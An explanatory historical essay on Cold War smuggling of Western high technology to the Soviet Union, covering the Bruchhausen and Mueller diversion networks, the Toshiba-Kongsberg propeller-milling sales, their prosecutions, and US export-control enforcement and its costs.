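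The group then exported the goods through a different company. In 1979 and 1980, Consolidated Protection Development and Continental Technology bought the goods, and Atlantic Universal Supply and Universal Digital exported them. Tittel told Maynard that this kept suppliers from learning that their products were going abroad. When a supplier visited the office, Maynard had to hide every document that mentioned Universal Digital.

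The export papers were false too. Judge Canby's ruling on Bruchhausen's appeal, *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Werner Bruchhausen, Defendant-appellant* (1992), describes two sets of invoices. The set sent to Bruchhausen in Germany gave the true value, while the set shipped with the goods gave a tenth of it, because he believed that customs officers were less likely to search low-value shipments. His agents also wrote vague words such as "electrical" on the Shipper's Export Declaration, the form on which an exporter describes a shipment to the government. He told them not to apply for export licences, which would have given customs more control over the shipments.

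Kamino International, a freight forwarder, had papers for 19 of Maluta's shipments between November 1979 and February 1980. The three shipments to India all had valid export licences, so the exporters knew how to get them, but the other 16 went to West Germany without any.

In the spring of 1980, investigators closely followed two shipments: a computerised drafting system from California Computer Products and a pair of high-pressure oxidation systems for chip-making from Gasonics. Maluta told the drafting system's salesman that he would use it to design parts for security systems that Kamino made, but Kamino was his freight forwarder.

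| | Drafting system | Oxidation systems |
|---|---|---|
| Use that Maluta gave the seller | Designing semiconductor devices, then a move to Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona | Manufacturing in the United States, at a top-security installation at Fort Huachuca |
| Description on the export papers | "Meters" in one set, typesetting parts and tables in another | Furnaces |
| Price | $90,360 | About $261,000 |
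| Lowest declared value | About $4,091 | About $3,445 |
| Recipient on the export papers | Techma, Düsseldorf | An electronics dealer in Bad Reichenhall, West Germany |
| Intended destination | Moscow | Moscow |

The declared values were about 5 percent and 1 percent of the prices, well below the tenth that Canby described.

By the time the drafting system reached Düsseldorf airport in West Germany, its papers named a new recipient, a freight forwarder in Zurich. Hans-Jürgen Koenig, who managed two of the group's German firms, told American investigators that his colleagues believed they were breaking no German law because the goods only passed through the country and never formally entered it. Koenig doubted this, and pointed out that goods in transit also needed licences. The borax trader whose railway wagon crossed West Germany in 1958 had relied on much the same gap.

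A receptionist recalled wire transfers of about $100,000 from Düsseldorf to California roughly once a week. Koenig said Maluta earned $2,000 to $3,000 a month in salary and another $25,000 through a fictitious advertising account. The group had set aside $150,000 for Maluta's legal fees in case he was arrested. In May 1980 Bruchhausen flew to Los Angeles without warning, searched the files with Koenig, and found that Maluta had been overcharging him by 10 to 20 percent. Bruchhausen dismissed Maluta and Tittel. About two weeks later, American customs agents searched the same offices.

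### The conviction and its reversal

In August 1981 a federal grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Bruchhausen, Maluta, Tittel and Dietmar Ulrichshofer, who owned the Bad Reichenhall business and another in Vienna. A court found Maluta guilty of conspiracy, unlicensed exports, false export documents and tax offences. Tittel pleaded guilty to lesser charges and received two years in prison and a $25,000 fine. Bruchhausen and Ulrichshofer, who were in Europe, remained out of reach of the US courts. Ulrichshofer was still a fugitive during the 1982 hearings, so the charges against him had not been tested in court.

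British authorities arrested Bruchhausen on 8 May 1985. A month later a second grand jury charged him with sixteen counts of wire fraud, the use of electronic communications (in his case telexes) to obtain money or property by deception. After his extradition a judge sitting without a jury convicted him on fifteen counts, and on 1 May 1987 she sentenced him to 15 years in prison and a $15,000 fine.

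The Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc* records the arguments at sentencing. Prosecutors said the exports were worth more than $6 million and that some of the equipment let the Soviet bloc monitor NATO forces. Bruchhausen answered that he had used the same legal loopholes as large American corporations abroad. His lawyer argued that buying goods in one country and selling them in another was what some people called capitalism.

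The appeal court reversed all fifteen convictions in 1992. The wire fraud law protected property, so the prosecution had to show that Bruchhausen's lies had deprived someone of property. The government argued that it had a property interest in the goods because export law allowed it to seize them if they were exported illegally. Judge Canby found this possible future claim "too ethereal" to count as property.

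Whether the manufacturers had lost property was a closer question. They had received the full price and lost only control over where their products went after the sale, which the court did not accept as a property right. Prosecutors replied that the promise of domestic use was part of what the manufacturers had bargained for. They cited a Supreme Court ruling that a newspaper lost property when its employees leaked unpublished columns to brokers, even though the paper lost no money. Canby thought the comparison strained, because courts had long treated confidential business information as property and had no similar tradition for the destination of goods.

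Canby preferred a case about state employees who had made an insurance seller share its commissions with companies they had a stake in. The state would not have agreed to this had it known, but nobody showed that it had paid more or received less insurance, and the Supreme Court found that it had lost no property. He added that judges should choose the harsher reading of a criminal law only when Congress has stated it clearly. Another federal appeals court had taken the opposite view in 1991.

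Judge Fernandez agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He wrote that ownership includes the right to refuse to sell, even at a fair price. Otherwise, anyone could take another person's property by paying its market value. Watkins-Johnson sold only to buyers who certified that the goods would stay in the country. In his view, a buyer who lied about this had obtained the equipment by fraud "just as surely as if the buyer had issued a rubber check". Fernandez still voted to reverse because the trial judge had not clearly based the conviction on this theory. The third judge, Kozinski, joined both opinions and called them entirely consistent, which is hard to reconcile with Fernandez's statement that he could not agree with the majority's conclusion.

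The ruling made the written assurance a weaker legal deterrent. In the western states that the court covered, prosecutors could no longer treat a lie to a fully paid manufacturer as wire fraud, and had to prove an export offence or some other crime. The ruling did not legalise the exports. Canby noted that Bruchhausen might still be punished under other laws, and the 1981 indictment had included export charges. Fernandez's argument seems stronger for the Watkins-Johnson sales, where the manufacturer had made the destination a condition of selling.

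### Mueller's VAX computers

Richard Mueller, another West German, operated on a larger scale, if US officials were right. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said his network once had more than 75 firms in Austria, France, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and West Germany. It alleged that between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars to the Soviet Union. The United States and West Germany wanted him for illegal exports. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* (1984) quoted the CIA's deputy director as being in awe of Mueller's ability to hide behind front companies, and reported that by late 1984 he was working from behind the Iron Curtain. The evidence about him therefore comes mostly from officials and the press, and has not been tested in court as Bruchhausen's case was.

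In 1981 the US government put Mueller on a list of customers barred from receiving high-technology goods. Time reported that he still bought two new VAX 11-780 computers and other equipment between 1981 and 1983. Soviet engineers wanted the VAX, a powerful minicomputer made by Digital Equipment Corporation of Massachusetts, for designing chips. Mueller bought from Digital's West German subsidiary through Deutsche Integrated Time, a firm he controlled. US officials had assumptions about where the missing machines had gone, but no proof.

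The shipment that made him famous followed in 1983. One of his front companies in South Africa received VAX computers from the United States. The computers were then to go to another front company in West Germany and on to Sweden, the last stop before the Soviet Union. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that the manufacturer, Digital Equipment, had apparently delivered them to South Africa itself. If so, Digital had made an ordinary export to a foreign customer, and the diversion began only when the computers left South Africa.

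The first seizure was in Hamburg, where the Swedish container ship *Elgaren* was due to stop for seven hours. US officials warned their West German colleagues only the day before. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge then refused a search warrant for insufficient evidence, and that a three-member appeal panel overturned the refusal as the ship's departure approached. *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983), in which the US treasury secretary thanked the West German finance minister, dates the detention to 9 November. It describes the cargo as travelling in violation of American law and does not mention German law, which may help explain the first judge's refusal.

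Later that month Swedish officials stopped more of the equipment in the port of Helsingborg. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden deciding whether computer goes back to US* reported that this happened one hour before the crates were to leave. The crates were probably less likely to get away than that suggests, since police and customs officers had reportedly been watching them since the weekend. The cargo was commercial computer equipment, not the complete American missile guidance system the article described, although Stephen Bryen, a Defense Department official, told Congress that its configuration matched that of several highly classified American defence systems.

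Accounts differ on how much the two governments recovered. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they seized several VAX computers and thirty tons of related equipment, in seven of fifteen containers. Bryen told the magazine that the rest had reached the Soviet Union. The 1985 white paper counted seven large VAX computers in the attempted diversion and reported that Sweden and West Germany had seized much of the equipment. In both accounts some of the shipment was missing, but one counted containers and the other computers, so the figures can't be combined to calculate the share recovered.

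The Defense Department ended up with the VAX machines from Hamburg, according to Tech Monitor, citing the New York Times. It traded them to the Air Force for an older IBM computer, which it used to track export licences. The department also put up a sign dedicating the computer centre to the KGB for having funded it.

### A lawful shipment through Austria

Some buyers did not need to break the law. In the summer of 1986, two shipments of specialised computers and related equipment, worth an estimated $11 million, went through Austria to East Germany. US officials told the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) that the machines had very probably gone on to the Soviet Union. The newspaper called this one of the biggest unauthorised transfers of American high technology to the East, but the officials said the shipments had violated no laws.

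Austria was not a member of CoCom, so it did not have to ask the committee before goods left for East Germany. Without adjusting for inflation, the two shipments were worth more than the total the Senate staff counted for four years of Bruchhausen's purchases. Officials could still object to the shipments diplomatically, and both Austria and Sweden later tightened their controls.

### Who noticed, and when

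Bruchhausen and Mueller exploited the fact that suppliers and officials mostly checked names. Mueller was on the American list, but the order named Deutsche Integrated Time as the buyer. Bruchhausen's main company changed its name while keeping the same customers. In February 1980 the security manager of Watkins-Johnson sent the Commerce Department a list of the names Bruchhausen's company had used since 1975, and wrote that "we are concerned that there may be a reason".

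By then the department had known of the network for almost two years. In June 1977 someone signing as a former employee wrote to the American consulate in Düsseldorf, saying that the group was falsifying export documents and assembling a complete system for making semiconductors. A second anonymous letter, in February 1978, named several of the companies and described the route through West Germany and Zurich. The State Department translated both letters and sent them that spring to Commerce's enforcement division, which did not open an investigation.

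The next warning came in April 1979, when the manufacturer Perkin-Elmer told Commerce that Maluta had ordered a Micralign, a chip-making machine worth more than $150,000. The company had heard that the Soviet Union was offering several million dollars for one. An agent visited Maluta, who said that he knew little about export rules and would cancel the order. The cancellation was suspicious, since a company with a real use for the machine had no obvious reason to give it up, but there is no sign that the agent looked further.

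Fairchild was cautious in a different way. Over the winter it held up several memory testers worth $740,000, and a sales manager looked into Maluta's background. He learned that Maluta had served with the US Air Force and held a top-secret clearance. He also reported that the FBI and defence intelligence saw no reason to refuse the sale, and in January 1980 he recommended delivery. These checks covered Maluta's character and record, so they could not show whether he had a factory.

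Watkins-Johnson's manager asked about the equipment instead. Maluta had said that one receiver was for an intrusion detection system at Fort Huachuca, and the manager doubted that the base needed anything so complex. On 13 March 1980 Robert Rice, a Commerce agent, telephoned the base and learned that neither Maluta nor his company had ever had a contract there. The call disproved a story that signed assurances had protected for years. This case fits the Defense Department's view that manufacturers were mostly victims, but several manufacturers were also best placed to notice the fraud because they knew what their machines were for.

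Customs declarations were less likely to expose a shipment. Commerce had five or six export inspectors for the whole country, five at Kennedy airport in New York. Exporters filed about nine million declarations a year, and the department reviewed 230,154 in fiscal year 1981, or roughly one in forty. An inspector reading a form that described $4,000 of typesetting parts would have had to open the crate or know what the manufacturer had charged to tell that the form was false. When customs officers later searched their files at Kennedy for the drafting system's declarations, they found no copies.

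Minority staff presented these figures to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. They wanted to move enforcement from Commerce to the Customs Service, and they got much of their information from customs agents and prosecutors. Their harsher judgements of Commerce therefore deserve some caution, though the dates of the unanswered letters are harder to dispute.

After Rice took his findings to prosecutors in Los Angeles, customs agents used the shipments to trace the network. They let the drafting system fly to Düsseldorf and followed it there, and German customs seized it on 16 May 1980. The agents also removed the oxidation systems from their crates and filled two similar crates with sand. The Customs Service paid for this, at an estimated cost of $10,000, because Commerce had refused to. The sand travelled by air to Munich and then by truck to Vienna, where a forwarder booked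 it through Amsterdam to a Soviet purchasing agency in Moscow. According to the staff summary, Ulrichshofer opened a crate on the evening of 3 June to put in an operating manual and discovered the switch. He cancelled the shipment at 1:10 the next morning, but the investigators already knew the whole route.

Seizing Mueller's shipment in transit depended on a late warning and a court willing to reverse itself within hours. Equipment was even harder to recover after delivery, because no Western inspector could visit a Soviet factory. One piece that did come back was a tuner for a Watkins-Johnson receiver, which reportedly broke down in Soviet hands in late 1979. The purchasing agency in Moscow sent it to Ulrichshofer for repair. He passed it to Bruchhausen's firm in Düsseldorf, which shipped it to the United States, where customs agents seized it in a Los Angeles suburb in October 1980.

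## What happened when the manufacturers themselves lied?

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled machines for cutting ship propellers. They dealt with a Soviet trade organisation under their own names, and got export licences by telling their governments that the equipment was much simpler than it was. American officials later blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines quieter. The machines probably helped Soviet shipyards make accurate propellers faster, but Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1960s.

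### The order

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study of the case, dates the first approach to autumn 1979. The Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which found Toshiba Machine. Because Wako also traded with Vietnam and had attracted export control officials' attention, C. Itoh, a large trading house and Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, took over the deal.

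The Soviet buyers wanted four MBP-110 milling machines, for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape propellers up to 11 metres across. Wicken puts each machine's weight at 100 to 120 tonnes, while King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts it at over 220,000 kilograms. The larger figure was probably meant to be in pounds, since 220,000 pounds is about 100 tonnes.

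A milling machine removes metal with a rotating cutter. In a numerically controlled machine, a computer or electronic circuit moves the cutter. Each direction in which the machine can slide or turn is called an axis. Two axes working together are enough to follow a curve on a flat plate, but a propeller blade both curves and twists, so the cutter has to slide and tilt at the same time, which takes more axes. The MBP-110 had nine axes and, according to the Tokyo District Court (1988), worked as a pair of five-axis machines that shared one axis.

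The buyers insisted on controls from Kongsberg, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer, which had recently won a large Soviet order. Kongsberg signed on 24 April 1981, for about $2 million according to Wicken. King's College London puts Kongsberg's share at $10.4 million, but may have confused it with a separate Toshiba order that had a similar price.

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes five contracts. In one, Tekmashimport bought the machines through C. Itoh, with five years of service and spare parts. In another, it bought the controls and their servicing from Kongsberg. In a third, Kongsberg agreed to send the controls to Japan, where Toshiba Machine would fit them to the machines before shipment. In the last two, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg each promised Wako a finder's fee.

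Toshiba Machine delivered the four machines to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984. In April 1983 it also agreed to sell four smaller five-axis milling machines for $10.7 million, and all four were working by late 1984.

Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install the machines, Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them, and Kongsberg's staff trained the operators. A shell company would have struggled to provide this support. Galeev and Sastry call the case shameless because nobody tried to hide the equipment by sending it through third countries. The Norwegian controls did pass through Japan, but as parts for a Japanese machine.

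### The machine on paper and the machine in the crate

In the early 1980s, CoCom's rules allowed members to sell machine controls to the Soviet bloc if the controls moved no more than two axes at once and contained no programmable computer. A government could license three-axis controls case by case. The two manufacturers therefore described their equipment as meeting the two-axis limit.

| | As declared | As delivered |
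|---|---|---|
| Toshiba's first four machines | Model TDP 70/110, with two axes | Model MBP-110, with nine axes |
| Kongsberg's controls | The permitted version of the NC2000, for two axes | A version of the NC2000 for nine axes |
| Destination and use | A civilian site in Leningrad, to improve the electricity supply | The Baltic shipyard, to cut ship propellers |
| Toshiba's second four machines | Simple drilling machines | Milling machines with five axes |

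Toshiba Machine hid the machines' full capabilities even from staff in its own factory. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, its engineers showed Soviet visitors only the simple functions during working hours, and demonstrated the rest after the other staff had gone home. The company also spread the income from one shipment over two half-year accounts so nobody would notice a jump in sales.

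Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided on export licences without review by any other ministry. The National Academies describe a system based largely on trust, in which officials expected firms to describe their goods truthfully. None of MITI's inspectors questioned the application for the TDP 70/110, although that model did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures. Wrubel also cites Japanese press reports that a MITI official had advised the company on ways around the CoCom rules, which would mean that not everyone in the ministry was an innocent victim of the false papers.

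In August 1977 Kongsberg gave the Norwegian Trade Ministry a list of products, with a note that the NC2000 was new and not under embargo. Later applications referred to this list and did not state the number of axes. Kongsberg made versions of the NC2000 for two, three, four, five and nine axes, so officials could learn very little from the name. When the ministry reread the applications in early 1987, after a warning from the Americans, it found no sign of a breach in them.

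Neither country's customs service had the means to inspect exports physically. Officials also expected smuggling to come from small traders using roundabout routes, not from a state-owned arms manufacturer or a well-known Japanese firm. In the previous cases, a telephone call to an American army base could expose an invented use. Here the seller was a real company that made the product named in the Norwegian application, so to discover the lie an official would have had to examine the equipment or find someone who knew what the buyer had ordered.

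### The French sales

Toshiba Machine had refused a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s. According to Time, its managers were frustrated when a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled it. When Soviet officials hinted at a new order in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

This account comes from an inquiry that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, commissioned from a New York law firm. Donald Zoeller, who led it, told The Christian Science Monitor that people at the highest level of Toshiba Machine had approved the sales. The inquiry found that the deception went no higher than Toshiba Machine, a finding that favored the parent company, which had paid for the inquiry. The French sales did take place, however. Norwegian police found that between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg had supplied programmable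 controls for five-axis machines that Ratier-Forest delivered to the Soviet Union. The customers included the Baltic shipyard and another yard in Kiev, and the machines cut ship propellers, turbine blades and propeller models.

These early sales less clearly broke the rules. At a CoCom meeting in 1976, France was reported to disagree with the American and British view that the embargo covered the whole package, so it had not submitted the sale to the committee. Norway had not thought that parts suppliers needed an import certificate. The meeting established that they did, but Norway still did not ask for certificates for controls going to the French firm. Toshiba Machine may therefore have lost its first order because a rival's government read the same rules more loosely.

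Later sales through France are harder to excuse. Between 1981 and 1983 Kongsberg sold ten five-axis controls for machines made by Forest Line, Ratier-Forest's successor, and lied to its own government about them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* cited American sources who described an investigation into equipment sales that had continued until at least 1986.

The Norwegian police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 and judged that 112 broke CoCom rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* put the total at 140 and reported that they had helped the Soviet Union make silent submarine propellers. They can't all have done so, since 58 were part of an order for Atommash, a manufacturer of power-plant equipment.

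The figure of 112 is exactly the number of controls left after subtracting the 29 ordinary two-axis models. It therefore seems to include 32 sold before the 1976 meeting, for which the police did not blame Kongsberg, and 55 three-axis controls that Norway might have licensed if the firm had applied. Wicken considers 17 of the sales serious: three programmable controls for Atommash, the ten for Forest Line and the four for Toshiba.

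Kongsberg's motive was mostly survival. The division that made its machine controls had rarely made a profit, and by the early 1980s the company was threatening to close it. The division specialised in controls for complicated machines, which CoCom barred it from selling to the East. The police found no sign that anyone had profited personally. Bernard John Green, the British head of sales to communist countries, said that Kongsberg would not have won the Toshiba order within the rules, and that the equipment was more or less obsolete anyway.

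### A letter from Moscow

Wako Koeki had dismissed its Moscow representative, Kumagai, who had helped arrange the sale. He reportedly threatened to reveal everything unless Toshiba paid him. Toshiba did not pay, and in December 1985 he exposed the sale in a letter to CoCom.

Some Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the case together from a series of clues. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a third version, in which American analysts discovered advanced propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987 and an investigation then led to the two firms. The case cannot have begun that way, because CoCom told Japan about Kumagai's letter in December 1985. American intelligence may still have made officials take the letter more seriously.

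MITI's first investigation failed. Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story, and employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The United States began to press harder in December 1986, and two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo to explain the case in detail. The Americans told Norway about the case in late January 1987. Norway's defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, later said his government was sceptical at first because earlier American accusations had proved unfounded.

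Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, mentioned the case to Congress on 12 March without naming the firms. The Washington Times then named them. In Japan, the publicity forced MITI to bring in the police, whose questioning finally showed that the story the executives had agreed on was false. Norwegian police confirmed the American account in the spring.

### Punishment in three countries

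Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year from 22 May 1987. King's College London reports that the ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, or 12 percent of its exports. C. Itoh could not sell machine tools to the bloc for three months, while Wako Koeki, which had brought the parties together, received only a letter of reprimand. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone called the sales "a grave act of betrayal", as the Los Angeles Times' *Japan’s High-Technology Sales to Soviets a Betrayal* reported.

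The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, company officials had admitted disguising the five-axis and nine-axis machines as two-axis models. The convictions and admissions give this case a firmer factual basis than the one against Richard Mueller, which no court had tested.

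In Norway, breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime in itself. Prosecutors could charge people only with giving the Trade Ministry false information, so they first charged only Green, who had signed the applications. They charged three people in October 1987, after the wider investigation. The government closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, including its Moscow office, and barred everyone who had taken part in the illegal sales from working for Kongsberg again. The parent company broke up that autumn, but enormous losses had already put it in trouble.

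The American sanctions are often exaggerated. Galeev and Sastry, for example, write that the White House fully banned imports of Toshiba products. Congress did consider something close to that. According to Time, the harshest proposal would have kept Toshiba's goods out of the United States for up to five years, at a cost of as much as $2.8 billion a year. *Is Tokyo Fulfilling Lenin's Prediction?* (Conboy 1987) notes that by August 1987 the House of Representatives had also voted to stop the sale of Toshiba products on military bases.

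The final law, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, was narrower. It banned imports from the two subsidiaries, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, for three years. It also barred federal agencies from buying from them or their parent companies, with exceptions for some defence supplies and spare parts. Toshiba Corporation could still sell televisions and computers to Americans.

The Reagan administration had opposed mandatory sanctions. A government paper later released by the CIA argued that they would discourage other countries from cooperating on export controls and invite retaliation. Japan argued that the parent company should not suffer for sales it had known nothing about. That argument became more awkward in August 1987, when, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, the agency told American officials of strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation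 itself had been transferring microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. This evidence concerned other sales, so it did not show that the parent company had known about the propeller machines.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. American politicians claimed that the sale had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. Other estimates started at $1 billion, and King's College London found some as high as $100 billion. This range suggests that nobody could reliably measure the damage.

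The officials who publicised the case also had a reason to stress the harm. In early 1987 the House had voted for a bill that would have lifted controls on about 40 percent of the goods they covered, and Perle's office was fighting it. Perle told Congress that the bill would open the way to "dozens of Toshibas". Norway and Japan had a reason to play down the harm, since some members of Congress wanted them to pay for new detection equipment.

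A propeller makes noise in two main ways. When the blades turn fast enough, they create bubbles that collapse loudly, which engineers call cavitation. The blades also produce a regular tone as they cut through the disturbed water behind the hull. Both effects depend on blade shape. Swept-back blades, for example, perform better in the disturbed water and can turn more slowly.

A many-axis machine reproduces such a shape accurately. Workers first cast the propeller in a mould, the machine cuts away the surplus metal, and craftsmen may then finish the surface by hand. But someone has to design the shape first. Soviet researchers had published important work on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974, and an American specialist in submarine warfare told the Washington Post that the real breakthroughs were in design, not in Toshiba's milling. Kongsberg supplied design software along with its controls,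 so the sale may have helped a little with design too.

Soviet factories could also make quiet propellers without the machines. Wicken found that Norwegian and American experts apparently agreed on this, and American yards still did much of the same work by hand. Handwork was slow, however, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. The Norwegian government and the head of its defence research institute therefore argued that the machines did harm mainly by increasing production capacity, which let Soviet yards fit good propellers to more submarines sooner. This seems the most convincing argument that the machines had a real military effect, and it holds even if Soviet engineers learned nothing new from them.

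The dates fit poorly with the larger claims. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, but Soviet submarines had been getting steadily quieter since the late 1960s. The Norwegian institute estimated that many small improvements had halved their noise roughly every three years. At that rate, noise falls to a twentieth in about thirteen years, so these improvements could have produced the whole reduction before a Toshiba machine cut its first propeller.

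In 1985 Norway's chief of defence named four new classes of submarine that were quieter than older ones. Two of them, Oscar and Typhoon, had appeared in 1981 and 1983, too early for their original propellers to have come from the sale. The other two, Sierra and Akula, appeared in 1984 and 1985, so they could have had propellers made on the new machines, but they also had new hulls and engines. A nuclear submarine's machinery, its pumps and the water flowing past its hull also make noise, and Wicken concludes that machinery was probably the largest source. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare in the US Navy, described the Soviet gains as "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

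Supporters of the claim said that American submarines had followed one Soviet submarine to port and that it was much quieter when it left. A new propeller might have caused this, but the shipyard could have altered the machinery during the same stay.

It is not certain which machines cut submarine propellers. According to Wrubel, American officials first blamed the nine-axis machines, but later believed that the Soviet Union used those for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines for submarines. The five-axis machines were not all running until late 1984, which leaves even less time for them to have made submarines quieter. Wicken's list of serious sales includes no Kongsberg controls for the five-axis machines, so the Norwegian firm may have had little to do with the part of the sale that mattered most to submarines. The Baltic shipyard had also been able to buy French five-axis machines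 since the mid-1970s. If Western machines did help make propellers quieter, these earlier sales probably contributed.

Espionage may also explain why Soviet submarines became harder to detect. John Walker, an American naval officer, ran a spy ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years. His information showed that the US Navy could easily hear Soviet submarines, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to make them quieter. According to Wrubel, Soviet buyers went looking for better machine tools because of this warning. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, held Walker's ring responsible "in no small measure" for the quieter submarines. The ring had also revealed where the Navy's underwater listening equipment was, so a submarine that escaped detection might have been quieter, or its captain might have known which waters to avoid.

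The sale can explain an increase in the number of accurate propellers Soviet yards could make from about 1984, but not the improvements of the previous fifteen years or quieter engines. How much it contributed after 1984 is uncertain because navies keep their measurements of submarine noise secret.

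## How did governments try to close the routes, and at what cost?

In the 1980s the United States searched more outgoing cargo, published the names of firms it had barred from trading in American goods, claimed control over those goods even after export, and pressed neutral countries to help. American exporters applied for many more licences as a result, but nobody could show that deliberate diversion had fallen. American firms also lost sales in friendly countries because of the controls. The allies accepted the embargo on the Soviet Union but resented having to obey American law in their own countries.

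### Operation Exodus

The US Customs Service began Operation Exodus in October 1981. Officers randomly checked outgoing shipments and detained or seized those that lacked the necessary licence. By 1983 the operation had 300 full-time agents, according to Jensen-Eriksen's (2019) study of Finland's trade with the East, *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*. The Commerce Department had previously relied on a handful of inspectors.

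Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in fiscal year 1981 to 122,606 in fiscal year 1985, faster than high-technology exports grew. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of the National Academies' 1987 study, says the likely reason is that many small firms had been exporting controlled goods for years without knowing they needed a licence, and learned the rules from Exodus and its publicity. This improved compliance among firms that had never meant to break the law, but the study's panel didn't know whether the campaign had also reduced intentional diversion.

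The panel reported that "numerous" shipments were seized or detained but gave no total. Even an exact figure would not have answered the question, because seizures go up when officers open more crates, whether or not smugglers are sending more. An unlicensed crate may be on its way to a Soviet chip factory, or it may belong to a small firm that could not follow nearly 600 pages of regulations. An American customs officer stationed abroad said, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," and enforcement officials in Europe and Asia told the panel that Washington had them pursuing low-technology products that anyone could buy.

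Enforcement can also move a route without closing it. In *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*, a 1987 debate with Senator John Heinz, Stephen Bryen of the Defense Department said that Soviet buyers went to neutral countries when the United States tightened its controls, and to CoCom members when the neutral countries tightened theirs (Heinz and Bryen, 1987). Bryen was arguing for stricter controls, but the German delegate to CoCom had noticed the same pattern in 1958. Fewer seizures in the United States could therefore mean either that buyers had given up or that they had found suppliers in other countries.

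Convictions are not much better as a measure. An appeal court reversed all fifteen of Werner Bruchhausen's, and the equipment had gone east regardless.

### Denial lists

The Commerce Department published a Table of Denial Orders naming the firms it had suspended, and anyone who dealt with a listed firm in breach of an order also risked penalties. According to the National Academies, the department could fine a company up to $100,000 for each violation of the security controls, even an unintentional one. Every exporter therefore had to check its customers against the list at its own expense.

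Buyers could evade a list of names by ordering through a company that was not on it, as Richard Mueller did. Few allied governments published a similar list. According to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* of 1990, British officials told a visiting delegation that Britain kept an unpublished "gray list" of suspected violators but did not bar convicted firms from exporting. Serious offences carried unlimited fines and up to seven years in prison, which the officials thought was enough. Because the list was unpublished, honest British manufacturers could not check it before making a sale.

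In May 1985 the Commerce Department made foreign distributors do more of the checking. A distribution licence let an American firm send unlimited quantities of approved goods to approved distributors abroad, who could resell them within an agreed territory without seeking permission for each sale. The new rules required licence holders and distributors to keep detailed records and accept US inspections.

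A year later, firms holding about 18 percent of these licences told the National Academies that 32 percent of their approved foreign distributors had dropped off the licences. They attributed half of these losses to causes unrelated to the rules, such as poor sales, and 40 percent to the expense of complying or a refusal to comply. Most of the distributors that left kept buying under other licences, so the immediate loss of business was small, but officials had more individual applications to read.

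### American law on allied soil

Under the American re-export rule, a foreign owner of American goods generally needed Washington's approval to send them to any country for which a direct sale from the United States would have needed an individual licence. The rule also covered some foreign machines with American parts and some made entirely abroad using American technical data. The provision on technical data was an early form of today's foreign direct product rule. A French firm that put American chips in its equipment could therefore need permission from both Paris and Washington for one sale.

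The United States argued that it needed the re-export rule because goods would leak through any country that didn't police them. Bryen said Norway had six licensing officials and Japan had ten. The National Academies' panel, which disliked the rule, agreed that some CoCom members were not doing enough. Many of them did not check on buyers after delivery.

Canada, France, Japan, Britain and West Germany all objected to Washington's requirement for a second licence, and Canada, France and Britain passed laws to protect their sovereignty against it. They said they already controlled CoCom goods, so the requirement implied that Washington did not trust them. British industrialists told the visiting delegation in 1990 that the rule was "damned interference". French industrialists complained that it was complicated, available only in English, and helped American firms stay ahead. The panel found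 no substantive evidence that the United States used its controls for commercial advantage, and thought the controls mostly hurt American trade.

Foreign firms also largely ignored the rule. About 90 percent of re-export applications by value came from American companies and their foreign affiliates, although trade within such companies made up only 30 to 40 percent of American exports. In a sample from three large CoCom countries, affiliates of American firms submitted between 87 and 98 percent of the applications. The applications therefore came mostly from companies that Washington could already reach through their head offices. A front company buying for Moscow was unlikely to apply, and an honest foreign manufacturer could avoid the rule by designing American parts out of its products, which left the United States with no basis for controlling them.

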